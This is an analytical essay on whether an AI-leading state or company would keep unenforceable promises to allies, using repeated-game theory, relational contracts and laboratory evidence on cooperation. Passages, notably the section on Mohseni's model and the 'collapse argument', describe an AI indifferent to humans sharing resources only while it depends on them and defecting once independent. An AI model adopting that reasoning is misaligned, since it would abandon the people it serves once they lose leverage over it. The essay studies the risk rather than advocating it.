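# Whether an AI leader would keep its promises once it no longer needs its partners

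## How promises are kept when no court can enforce them

States regularly make promises to one another that no outside authority can enforce, such as trade concessions, arms limits and pledges of aid. Governments usually keep these promises anyway, largely because they would lose cooperation later if they broke them. It is unclear whether that reason would still hold for a state or company with a very large lead in artificial intelligence (AI), since it might no longer need the cooperation.

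Suppose the state furthest ahead in AI, the AI leader, relies on a group of allies as its partners. One ally builds the machines that print advanced chips, another makes the chips, and all of them give the leader diplomatic support, for instance by refusing to sell the same chips to its rivals. In return, the leader promises them a share of what AI later earns, paid every year out of its tax revenue. By the time that revenue is large, many of the partners' chips will already be running in the leader's data centres.

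Both sides gain from this bargain if the leader keeps its promise. But the leader may later have reason to break it, and the allies can see this before they sign. Social scientists call this a commitment problem. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of countries that may agree to share medical supplies in a pandemic, then come under great pressure to renege when the crisis arrives.

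Within one country, the allies would write a contract. In his Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, the game theorist Robert Aumann (2005) pointed out that contracts let people reach outcomes that self-interest alone would rule out, but only where someone, such as a national court, can enforce them. Great powers have no such court above them. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have consented to its jurisdiction, and it has no police. The winner of a case may turn to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after the Court had ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States and China both hold a veto, so either, as AI leader, could block enforcement of a claim for unpaid AI revenue.

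Companies are better placed because courts can enforce some of their promises. A chip supplier can sue an AI company over an unpaid invoice and expect to win. A promise of a fair share of the gains from advanced AI is much harder to enforce, because a judge would have to decide which profits count, what the parties meant before anyone knew what the technology would do, and how much the supplier has lost. The AI company might also move the profitable business into a subsidiary that never signed the agreement. If the two companies are in different countries, the supplier also needs a court that can reach the AI company's assets. Courts can therefore enforce the precise, checkable terms of such a bargain, but the rest must be self-enforcing, which means that keeping the promise must be in the AI company's own interest.

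### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of how such an interest arises is a game with two players. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used it to ask when self-interested parties will cooperate without a central authority, and counted nations among those parties. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing what the other will do. Treat the allies as a single player for the moment, and let each round last a year. With Axelrod's payoffs, the running case looks like this:

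| | Allies supply | Allies withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pays the share | leader 3, allies 3 | leader 0, allies 5 |
| Leader keeps everything | leader 5, allies 0 | leader 1, allies 1 |

If the allies supply, the leader gets 5 by keeping everything and 3 by paying. If they withhold, it gets 1 by keeping everything and 0 by paying. The leader therefore does better by keeping everything, whatever the allies do. The allies face the same payoffs, so both sides defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and when it is played only once, the allies can't rely on the leader's promise.

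Axelrod requires only that the four payoffs rank in this order and that mutual cooperation yield more than taking turns exploiting each other (3 a round against an average of 2.5). The two players' payoffs can differ in size and even in units, so the game can describe a superpower and a small country with one excellent chip factory.

Repetition changes the result because the allies can make next year's supplies depend on this year's payment. The effect of expected future dealings on present conduct is called the shadow of the future. To measure it, let the discount factor δ be the weight, from 0 to 1, that the leader gives next year's payoff relative to this year's. Suppose the allies follow what Axelrod calls permanent retaliation, in which they supply as long as the leader pays and never again after one breach.

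A leader that pays every year collects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A leader that breaks its promise now collects 5 this year. From next year on the allies withhold, the leader's best reply is to keep everything, and it gets 1 a year:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Paying is at least as good as breaking when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

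δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

By breaking its promise, the leader gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in every later year. With δ at 0.9, paying is worth 30 and breaking is worth 14. With δ at 0.3, paying is worth about 4.3 and breaking about 5.4. Delaying the breach does not change the comparison, because the leader faces the same calculation each year. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the threshold more generally as g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from a breach divided by what mutual cooperation yields over mutual defection. In this game g is 2/2 = 1, so the threshold is again 0.5.

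The threshold for δ rises with the gain from breaking the promise. Aumann's own example shows this, and it is closer to the running case because only one party does the dividing. Rowena can split evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin can punish her, which leaves both with nothing. If he threatens to punish forever after one greedy split, Rowena compares 10 a year with a single 100, and she keeps splitting evenly only if δ is at least 0.9. A leader may therefore keep a promise to share a modest yearly surplus even if it would break a promise to share one enormous windfall.

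Two different things go into δ. Axelrod gives two reasons why the future counts for less than the present: players value later payoffs less, and they may never meet again. The discount factor is the product of the two, patience multiplied by the chance that the relationship continues. A leader that values next year's payoff at 0.95 of this year's, and sees a 90% chance that the bargain will still be alive by then, has a δ of about 0.86. It keeps its promise. Lower the chance of continuation to 50% and δ falls to about 0.48, just under the threshold, and the same leader now breaks it. Its patience has not changed at all. (The relationship also has to be open-ended, since a last round that both sides know in advance can unravel cooperation all the way back to the first.)

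### What the folk theorem permits

The result holds well beyond this one game. Game theorists call the general version the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. If the players are patient enough and their dealings have no known end, self-interest can sustain any arrangement that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself if the others all worked against it. Aumann calls repetition an enforcement mechanism, which partly substitutes for a court.

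The theorem is weak as a forecast because it allows many outcomes and provides no way to tell which one the players will reach. If a 30% share for the allies can be self-enforcing, perhaps a 3% share can be too, or no sharing at all. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own conduct.

Experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers in which people played prisoner's dilemmas for money, many of them repeated games that ended at random. By the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it was not. So the threshold matters a great deal, but about half of players did not start by cooperating even when cooperation could be sustained.

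One reason players defect is fear of being the only one to cooperate. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the other side is ready to cooperate. If a player instead thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or to defect from the start, cooperating risks a first-round payoff of 0, and with the payoffs above the required δ rises to 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found more cooperation in games that met this stricter condition, though many players still defected. Even if an AI leader has good reasons to pay its allies, the allies must believe in those reasons before they ship the first chip.

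### Three channels of enforcement

The calculation so far combines reasons for keeping a promise that can fail separately. The first is reciprocity, the injured partner's response. If the leader stops paying, the allies can stop shipping chips, withdraw diplomatic support, or strike back elsewhere, for example with tariffs. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009), a review of the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's theory of why states obey international law, calls withholding "reciprocity" and striking back "retaliation". This section uses "reciprocity" for both because both depend on what the injured partner is able and willing to do.

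The allies may not be willing to punish a leader that breaks its promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, they lose nothing by withholding once they expect the leader to defect, since they get 1 instead of 0. In Aumann's game, however, Colin gives up his last point each time he punishes, and Rowena may doubt that he would do it forever. Aumann and Lloyd Shapley worked out a theoretical solution, in which players punish only until the breach is no longer profitable, and also punish anyone who fails to carry out a punishment. This would be hard for a chip-making country to do if the offender were its largest customer.

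Punishing a broken promise is harder when the leader has several partners, because each ally wants the leader punished but would rather another ally did it. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. In his model, a state will impose sanctions despite opposition from others if the breach harms it more than the sanctions would, counting both its material losses and the political damage from that opposition. The sanctions deter the breach only if they would hurt the offender more than keeping its word would. An ally with a lot at stake might therefore act alone, while a dozen allies with little at stake might all wait for each other. Some responses are also useless as threats. For example, an ally that had promised the leader to adopt safety rules for its own AI companies would mostly harm itself by scrapping them.

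Reputation works through third parties, who watch how the leader treats its allies and infer how it would treat them. A country that was about to host the leader's data centres might demand payment in advance after seeing it break a promise to an ally. Axelrod deliberately leaves this effect out of his basic game, in which players know only the history of their own dealings with each other. Adding it lowers the required δ. If warier third parties reduce the leader's yearly payoff after a breach from 1 to 0, the required δ drops from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Guzman gives reputation the leading role, but Thompson reads his theory as fairly pessimistic in the end, because reputation matters least when the stakes are high and when a state does not expect to rely on its promises in future.

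The remaining channel is the value of future trade, which a breach can destroy even if no one tries to punish the leader. For example, an ally might be counting on its share of AI revenue to build the next chip factory. If the money doesn't arrive, the ally can't build the factory, and the leader goes without the chips even if the ally forgives the breach. Thompson reports that the political scientist Robert Keohane makes a similar argument about international agreements in general. Keohane argues that states obey the rules partly because agreements are hard to create and replace, and a violation risks ending the whole agreement and its benefits.

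### Decisive strategic advantage

In Axelrod's game, neither player can eliminate the other, leave the game or change the other's payoffs. These conditions reasonably describe two trading states of similar strength, but they may not hold for a leader whose lead keeps growing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state might have such an advantage and never use it.

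A decisive strategic advantage is hard to gain, and how hard depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology sufficient for domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. It also distinguishes domination from the power to destroy, because a dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack. No state or company has a decisive strategic advantage in late 2026, because several states could still use their nuclear arsenals to devastate anyone who tried to dominate them. However, a leader could stop needing a particular ally's chips long before it could dominate everyone.

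Incentives to keep a promise can also change as the stakes rise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about bargaining between advanced AI systems, grants that repeated dealings and a visible history give a party reason to keep its commitments. But if the stakes rise over time, most parties will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they mean to do later. They will also expect fewer future dealings as it becomes possible to wipe out a rival. The same reasoning applies to a state. If the leader pays the allies' share on time while that share is small, the allies learn little about what it will do when the share is very large.

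## What exactly fails when a leader stops needing its partners

A few lines of algebra show how large a share the allies could enforce simply by being able to stop cooperating. The algebra also separates several problems that people tend to lump together when they worry about an AI leader breaking its word.

### The largest promise that future dealings can enforce

Let b be what the leader gains each year from its partners' cooperation, which in the running case is the allies' chips and diplomatic support. The leader receives b first, then decides at the end of the year whether to pay the promised amount, k. If it pays, the next year looks the same. If it doesn't, the partners stop cooperating for good, and the leader gets only its outside option, w, which is what it can earn without them. The partners may also be able to hurt the leader, for instance with sabotage or cyberattacks. Let c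 be the leader's yearly loss from that harm and from any third parties that grow warier after a breach.

When the leader decides, it already has this year's b, so only k and the future matter. Paying now and in every later year is worth

−k + δ(b − k)/(1 − δ),

and breaking the promise is worth

δ(w − c)/(1 − δ).

The leader pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling the terms in δk leaves

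k ≤ δ(b − w + c).

The bracket is the total the leader would lose each year after a breach, made up of its dependence on the partners (b − w) and the harm they can do (c). The discount factor reduces that loss because the loss only starts the year after the breach.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the leader owed 2 and stood to lose 4 a year, so the formula again gives a threshold of 0.5 for δ.

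Economists have known the general principle for decades. Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, put it as a rule for when to quit: a party stops if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that where no court enforces a contract, this restricts how much pay one side can promise the other. The partners can calculate such a limit for an AI leader too, if they know the numbers. With b at 10, some values are:

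| The leader's situation | δ | w | c | Largest enforceable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends heavily on its partners | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Depends on them just as much, but the relationship is half as likely to last | 0.45 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Barely needs them | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Doesn't need them | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't need them, but they can retaliate | 0.9 | 10 | 3 | 2.7 |

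The limit is an amount, but many promises are percentages, so a promise can grow past the limit if AI makes the leader rich. Suppose the leader's own research adds 100 to its yearly income whether or not the partners cooperate. Then b is 110 and w is 102. The limit is still 7.2 because the partners are exactly as useful as before. But a promise to pay them 20% of the leader's income has grown from 2 to 22, which is above the limit, so it can no longer be enforced.

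### Three ways for enforcement to fail

The relationship may become less likely to last, which lowers δ even though the partners are still useful in the meantime. An ally might lose a war, or a supplier might go bankrupt. If the chance that the bargain survives each year halves, δ drops from 0.9 to 0.45 and the largest enforceable payment drops from 7.2 to 3.6.

The partners may stop being useful, which raises w towards b. The leader might build its own chip factories, or its AI systems might find a way to do without the allies' machines. The two governments could still meet every year for a century, and the leader could fully expect them to, but the allies would no longer be able to withhold anything the leader needs.

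The partners may also lose the ability to retaliate, which lowers c. A leader that makes all its own chips may still have power lines and data centres that a neighbour could sabotage. If sabotage would cost the leader 3 a year, it will pay up to 2.7 a year to avoid it. Once its defences are good enough, it will stop paying that too. With δ at 0.9, a one-time loss of 30 next year deters the leader only as much as a loss of 3 every year.

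These failures call for different responses. A longer treaty might help if the relationship would otherwise lapse, but it wouldn't help a partner whose chips the leader no longer wants. The failures may also happen at different times. A leader could become self-sufficient in chips years before it is safe from attack, if it ever is.

Military alliances give some idea of how states behave when a partner's value changes. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) covers 304 alliances between pairs of states, signed from 1816 to 1989. States were more likely to end an alliance early after a member's power changed, a member made a new alliance elsewhere, or the outside threat faded. A new ally is the closest parallel to a rising w, since it gives a state a substitute for the old one. A fading threat lowers b. The finding on power is harder to use because it includes losses of power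 as well as gains, and a state may also drop an ally that has become too weak to help.

Only 34% of the alliances ended in violation. In another 25%, the members agreed to replace the alliance with one that had different obligations. The formula gives a reason to expect something similar from an AI leader. When w rises from 2 to 9, the leader still has an interest in giving its allies 0.9, so it may propose new terms instead of defaulting. The allies may accept, since 0.9 is better than nothing. They would then lose most of what they were counting on, even though nobody had formally broken a promise.

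All of this assumes that the partners know w, and they may not. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012) models a principal, such as an employer, who privately knows its outside option. A principal with the bargaining power wants to understate that option, because the other side will then work harder for a promised payment, and the principal can later renege. If the other side has the bargaining power, the principal wants to overstate its option to get better terms. In the running case, allies who believe that w is 2 might ship chips in return for a promised payment of 7. If w is really 9, the leader won't make even the first payment. One of Halac's examples of a broken promise is IBM, which abandoned an implicit no-layoffs agreement in the 1990s.

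### Impatience, hostility and new leaders

A leader may also break a promise for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as impatience. A government that gives next year half the weight of this year has a δ of 0.5 even if the relationship is certain to last, and it will give up at most 4 where a more patient government would give up 7.2. From the outside, impatience looks much like a relationship that is about to end, but the allies can't fix it by making the relationship more secure.

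Hostile intent raises the leader's cost of paying. Suppose the leader would give up 3 a year just to see an ally go unpaid. A payment of 5 then costs it 8, which is above the limit of 7.2, so it refuses. Without the hostility, it would have paid. But the promise can also fail without hostility, since a leader with w at 10 and c at 0 has no reason to pay even allies it likes.

A change of leadership can alter any of the numbers. If a new government sees no value in the allies' diplomatic support, it might put b at 6 instead of 10. The limit then halves to 3.6, although neither the chips nor the AI have changed. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, looked for this effect in alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that in nondemocratic states, a change in the groups supporting the leader was associated with breaking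 alliances early, but in democracies it had no effect. So for an ally of a democratic AI leader, a new chip factory may be a greater risk than an election.

Patell and Guest (2026) make a similar distinction in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. The "power shift problem" is that a loss large enough to keep the country to its promise today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that the country's aims may change, because other people take office or because the same people come to want different things. They add that the two problems might occur together, because no official has ever held that much power, so adversaries may expect the worst of anyone who does.

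Suppose a leader is extremely patient but needs nobody, so that its δ is 0.99, w equals b, and c is 0. The largest promise it will keep is 0.99 × 0 = 0. Making it more patient, or guaranteeing that the relationship lasts for ever, changes nothing, because δ only multiplies what is in the bracket, which is 0. Partners would therefore be mistaken to take comfort from a leader's long-term outlook unless that outlook includes some need for them.

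The other leader depends on its partners for 8 of its 10 this year, but is certain to win the AI race next year and need nobody afterwards. The partners could hurt it badly by withholding chips now, but by the time payment is due, they have already delivered this year's chips, and next year's are worth nothing to the leader. It too will pay 0, unless the partners can still retaliate after it wins. A win two years away changes little if everyone knows the date. Partners who expect no payment in the last year won't supply chips on credit that year, so they can't threaten to withhold those chips to make the leader pay this year.

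The dependent leader would still pay cash for chips on delivery because it needs them now, while the self-sufficient leader wouldn't buy them at all. Neither can credibly promise to pay later. How much the leader needs its allies now is therefore a poor guide to whether it will share its gains, because its dependence enforces a promise only if it lasts after the partners have done their part.

### Mohseni's model of dependence and leverage

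Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, finds a similar limit using a different approach. In this model, humans and AI systems bargain over a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni asks when exchange alone can make both sides better off than they would be without each other, if the AI doesn't care about humans at all.

Humans get a share x of the resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can be equally well off with a smaller share. They need sx to equal 1, which requires a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, that share is 0.1.

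The AI's output depends on how much it keeps and on whether humans are still contributing. Human workers, institutions and infrastructure need a minimum share, called the sustaining share, to keep going. If humans get at least that much, each unit of the AI's resources yields its full output, κ. Otherwise each unit yields only θκ, where θ is the AI's independence from humans. It ranges from 0 for an AI that can produce nothing without them to 1 for an AI that loses no output without them.

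If the AI keeps everything, it loses the human contribution and produces θκ. If it leaves humans a share x that sustains them, it produces κ(1 − x), so sharing is better for the AI only if x is below 1 − θ. Under Proposition 1, exchange can therefore leave both sides better off if and only if the share humans need and the sustaining share are both below 1 − θ. With s at 10 and a sustaining share of 0.1 or less, θ has to be below 0.9. If the sustaining share were 0.2, θ would have to be below 0.8.

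Capability, κ, cancels out of the comparison. A more capable AI gains more from human help, but its output without that help rises in the same proportion. An AI that became a thousand times more capable and still needed humans for a fifth of its output would have as much reason to share as before. The important question is therefore whether the AI can do without people. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, and grants that new tasks for humans might keep appearing.

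The second part of Proposition 1 adds γ, the output the AI would lose through conflict if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. The share humans need must now be below 1 − θ + γ. For an AI with θ at 0.95, dependence alone supports a share of only 0.05, which is half of what humans need when s is 10. If humans could also destroy 8% of its potential output, the limit would rise to 0.13 and a deal would be possible again, provided the sustaining share is also below 0.13.

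Only the threat of damage would give a fully independent AI a reason to cooperate, so humans would need to be able to destroy more than 10% of its output. Mohseni doesn't count such a relationship as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without humans. The arrangement is also fragile. Damage of 5 units is a quarter of an output of 20 but only half a percent of an output of 1,000, so γ shrinks towards zero unless humans' ability to do harm grows along with the AI's output.

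This is the earlier formula in another form. Dividing k ≤ δ(b − w + c) by b and setting δ to 1 gives 1 − w/b + c/b as the largest share the leader will pay, where w/b corresponds to θ and c/b to γ. Mohseni's version has no discount factor because nobody in it delivers first and waits for payment. The limit is tighter when partners do have to wait.

Under Proposition 2, the AI may be able to insist on a deal that is worse for humans even when a good bargain for both sides exists. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans end up with the larger of what they would have if bargaining failed and the payoff from the bare sustaining share. If s is 10, the sustaining share is 0.05, and humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff in a conflict, they get about 0.39, or 62% of what they had before AI. This holds even if the AI can produce nothing without them.

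Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. A mutually beneficial deal existed in 62.3% of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 36.8%, and Mohseni attributes the difference to the AI's bargaining power. (The percentages depend on the ranges chosen and are not probabilities.) Allies might therefore get little more than the cost of keeping their factories open, even if they have made sure that the leader needs them. Another of Mohseni's results suggests that they might get less if the leader can play them off against each other.

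An AI leader here means a state or a company, so the model needs some adapting. Mohseni adapts it in reply to the objection that AI may remain a tool. If it does, the other party to the bargain is the people who control the AI, and the question becomes whether those people care about everyone else, instead of whether the AI cares about humans. θ then measures how well the leader could do without its partners.

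Mohseni's test is whether humans are as well off as before AI, but the allies in the running case expect to be better off. If the leader promised them 30% of its output, its dependence and its exposure to harm would together have to exceed 30%, not 10%. A leader that fails the test has no reason to pay its allies, but that doesn't necessarily give it a reason to attack them. Mohseni likewise accepts that an AI which can get what it wants without taking anything from humans would leave them no worse off than before.

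### The collapse argument

The case for expecting a decisive leader to break its promises can be set out in six steps:

1. If no court can compel it, a leader keeps a costly promise only because of what its partners or onlookers could later withhold, because of what they could later inflict, or because of some other motive.
2. A leader with a decisive AI lead can produce or replace everything that others could withhold, so b − w is zero.
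3. Others can no longer inflict any harm that matters to such a leader, so c is zero.
4. No other motive is strong enough to make it pay.
5. A leader with a decisive AI lead will therefore break its promise.
6. Its partners can work this out beforehand, so they have little reason to rely on the promise now.

Step 5 follows from the four before it, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Published versions of the argument are usually much shorter. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should want this deal, because a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of all of it. But once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive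 to share. That one claim relies on steps 2, 3 and 4.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, describes the mechanism more explicitly. It argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) may amount to a single round, because whoever arrives first locks in the lead (a claim about δ), and that the loser has no second strike (a claim about c). The post also says that hacking, stolen models and freely available AI could each keep a winner from staying ahead. In that case steps 2 and 3 would both fail.

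Salib and Goldstein (2026), who propose giving AI systems legal rights, apply the same two conditions to AI. They write that the most powerful systems may neither need anything from humans nor run any risk in attacking them. But they don't think every superintelligent system would be in that position, because of comparative advantage: even a party that is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others and spending its limited time on what it does best. If they are right, b − w stays above zero for a long time. It would have to stay well above zero to protect a large promise, though, since a leader that gains 0.1 a year from its partners will give them less than that in return.

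Of these writers, Patell and Guest come closest to applying the argument to states. They write that states normally hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which depends on others having later chances to impose consequences. A state with a decisive AI lead might outgrow the international system, dominate it, or care less about how others treat it, and a ruined reputation could then do it little or no harm. They think some harm would probably remain, because ruling as a hated tyrant may be much less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but that it would probably not be enough on its own to make the state keep its promises.

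Their judgement is about a promise not to crush rivals, and breaking that promise could bring enormous gains. In their model, an aggressive state keeps it only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. A state that breaks a promise to pay allies an agreed share gains only the money it saves, so a penalty too small to prevent conquest might still be enough to keep a modest payment going.

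The same point applies to step 4. Suppose that keeping its word is worth m a year to the leader, whether from conscience, pride or domestic pressure. The limit on what it will pay each year then becomes δ(b − w + c) + m, which falls to m when the partners have no leverage left. If the leader earns 1,000 a year and has promised 10, it pays as long as m is at least 10, or 1% of its income. If it has promised 500, m has to be fifty times as large. The claim that no motive would be strong enough is therefore much more plausible when the leader has promised half its income than when it has promised 1%.

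Step 6 also has a gap, because partners who can't observe w may not know when the leader has stopped needing them and so lost that reason to keep its promise. If they do see this coming, they may try to prevent it, as the humans do in one of Mohseni's results.

The idea in Step 1 is older than the economics. Telser opened a later chapter on self-enforcing agreements with Machiavelli's advice that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so is against his interest and his reasons for giving it are gone. Machiavelli's advice and the formula both concern what a calculating leader would do, but people don't always calculate this way. Some players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled experiments cooperated even when δ was too low to give them a reason to.

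## Evidence on promise-keeping when the future shrinks

According to the formula, people should become less reliable as their future dealings become less likely or less valuable. Economists have tested this mainly by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma and varying the chance that each game continues. On average, players respond much as the theory predicts, but individuals make many mistakes, and a minority keep cooperating even when there can be no further rounds.

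### Open-ended games and fixed endings

An ally that expects four more years of trade with the leader should care whether the leader expects the trade to end after that. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested how much this matters with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. With a 3/4 chance of continuing, a game would last four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the players knew a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds.

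When the game had no chance of a second round, players in the die sessions cooperated 9% of the time. This rose to 27% with a 1/2 chance of continuing and 38% with a 3/4 chance. Longer games alone might explain such a rise, so the comparison with fixed endings is more informative:

| Round | Die decides, four rounds expected | Exactly four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% cooperate | 35% cooperate |
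| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

By round four, all remaining players had played the same number of rounds, but only those in the die sessions might play a fifth. They cooperated more than three times as often as players with a fixed ending, who cooperated 11% of the time. That is about the rate Dal Bó found in single-round games. Players with a fixed ending also cooperated less from the start, so they seem to have seen the end coming.

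The size of the temptation mattered too. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. In both, mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points a round more than mutual defection, but betraying a cooperative partner gained 35 points in one set and 25 in the other. Sustaining cooperation therefore required a δ, the chance of another round, of at least 0.54 in the first set and 0.45 in the second. With δ at 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the larger temptation and 19% under the smaller one.

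People need practice before δ has its full effect. From pooled data on 2,415 players, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the effect of raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 in one well-known version of the game. First-round cooperation would rise only from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, but from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. No government has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so none has had any practice, which makes an AI leader's behaviour harder to predict. But a government has advisers who can do the arithmetic, so it may behave more like an experienced player than a new one.

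Most of these experiments vary δ, whereas the main worry about an AI leader is a rising outside option, w. The pooled data contain some indirect evidence on that. In Axelrod's game, a player gets 1 a round once cooperation has broken down. If that fallback rises to 2, a player who breaks a promise loses only 1 a round afterwards instead of 2, and the δ required for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that first-round cooperation would then fall by roughly 25 percentage points among players in their seventh game. The parallel isn't exact, because both players in these games have the same fallback and know it from the beginning, whereas only the leader's outside option would improve, and it would do so partway through the relationship.

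### Playing against a robot that never forgives

When two people play each other, it is hard to tell whether a player who defects doesn't value the future or expects the other to defect first. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed this doubt in *Facing the Grim Truth* by replacing one player with a computer program that retaliated permanently after any defection. The human players knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

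With these payoffs, the threshold for δ is exactly 0.5, so a player should cooperate throughout a game when δ is higher and defect throughout when it is lower. In the experiment, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, with δ ranging from 0.1 to 0.7. Only 2% of the students and 1% of the workers made the best choice every time, as did 3% of another group of students who played with higher values of δ.

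Even so, players cooperated more when δ was higher. First-round cooperation rose from 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7 among the students, and from 26% to 74% among the online workers. The students responded more strongly than people usually do when they play each other, which suggests that uncertainty about the other player normally hides part of the effect.

Many of the errors were to cooperate when defecting would have earned the player more. With δ at 0.4, more than half of the players did this in the first round. Kindness probably doesn't explain it, because their partner was a program. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the problem hard fall back on habits from ordinary life, where cooperating usually benefits them. If officials have similar habits, a leader might keep paying its allies for a while after it stops needing them, until someone works out that it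 no longer has to.

Many players also made an error that would be worse for the allies. They began by cooperating, then defected in a round they guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common with experience. The chance of the game ending was the same in every round, so a player who was right to cooperate in round one was right to continue. A leader could make the same mistake by breaking its promise because it believes it is about to win the AI race. The breach would hurt its partners even if the leader turned out to need them for another ten years.

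### When everyone knows the last round

If both sides know when their cooperation will end, it can, in theory, collapse long before then. Suppose everyone knows that the leader will make all its own chips from year six. The allies expect no payment in year five, so they won't supply chips that year, which leaves the leader no reason to pay in year four either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Game theorists call this backward induction.

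The argument requires each side to be sure that the other is purely self-interested and reasons in the same way. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that a self-interested player may cooperate until near the end if it thinks there is even a small chance that the other player will cooperate until betrayed. Defecting early against such a player gives up several rounds of cooperation for a single gain.

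Real players behave more like this than like the pure theory. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments with 340 players and reports a new one. It finds that people gradually learn to cooperate until a round they choose and then defect for the rest of the game. With experience, they choose an earlier round. In most of the earlier experiments, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon fell to a low level.

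This unravelling can be very slow, and at first it may be invisible. In games of more than eight rounds, average cooperation rose with experience because players were learning to cooperate early on while also learning to defect near the end. In games of fewer than eight rounds, it fell. Embrey and colleagues also found that longer games encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. When they changed a game's length but held the value of cooperating constant, first-round cooperation barely changed. A distant date for the leader's self-sufficiency therefore helps the allies because it leaves more years of trade to lose, but they can't rely on the leader failing to think that far ahead.

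Most laboratory sessions last an hour or two, which is too short to show where unravelling stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) brought the same people back online for 20 consecutive weekdays. The 94 who completed the experiment played up to 400 games of ten rounds each, with a new anonymous partner each time. For about a week, players defected earlier and earlier within each game. Then the unravelling stopped, and overall cooperation never fell below 84%.

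It stopped because 36 of the 94 players almost never defected first, even in round ten. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. The other players still wanted to profit from their partners, but with so many reliable players around, they did better by cooperating for most of the game. In a simulation of the experiment, cooperation eventually collapsed back to the first round unless reliable players made up at least about 10% of the population.

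However, an AI leader's allies deal with only one leader, not a mix of reliable and unreliable ones, and that leader may or may not be like those 36 players. The other 58 were good partners for most of each game and then defected near the end. A leader like them could build up a long record of keeping its promises, but that record would be weak evidence of what it would do in the final year.

### How much cooperation survives when nothing can follow

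A fall in cooperation in the last round doesn't show how many people have stopped wanting to cooperate, since some defect only because they expect the other player to. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to distinguish these two groups. They had 180 people in the Netherlands play in pairs, with one player moving first. In the main version, the second player chose a response to each possible first move, once assuming the game would continue and once assuming this was the last round.

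This puts the second player in much the same position as the AI leader, which decides whether to pay after the allies have shipped the chips. Second players rewarded cooperation 48% of the time when the game was going to continue, but 21% of the time in the last round. In two further versions, which tested whether the unusual method affected people's choices, the last-round figures were 27% and 13%, though the 13% was based on only eight pairs.

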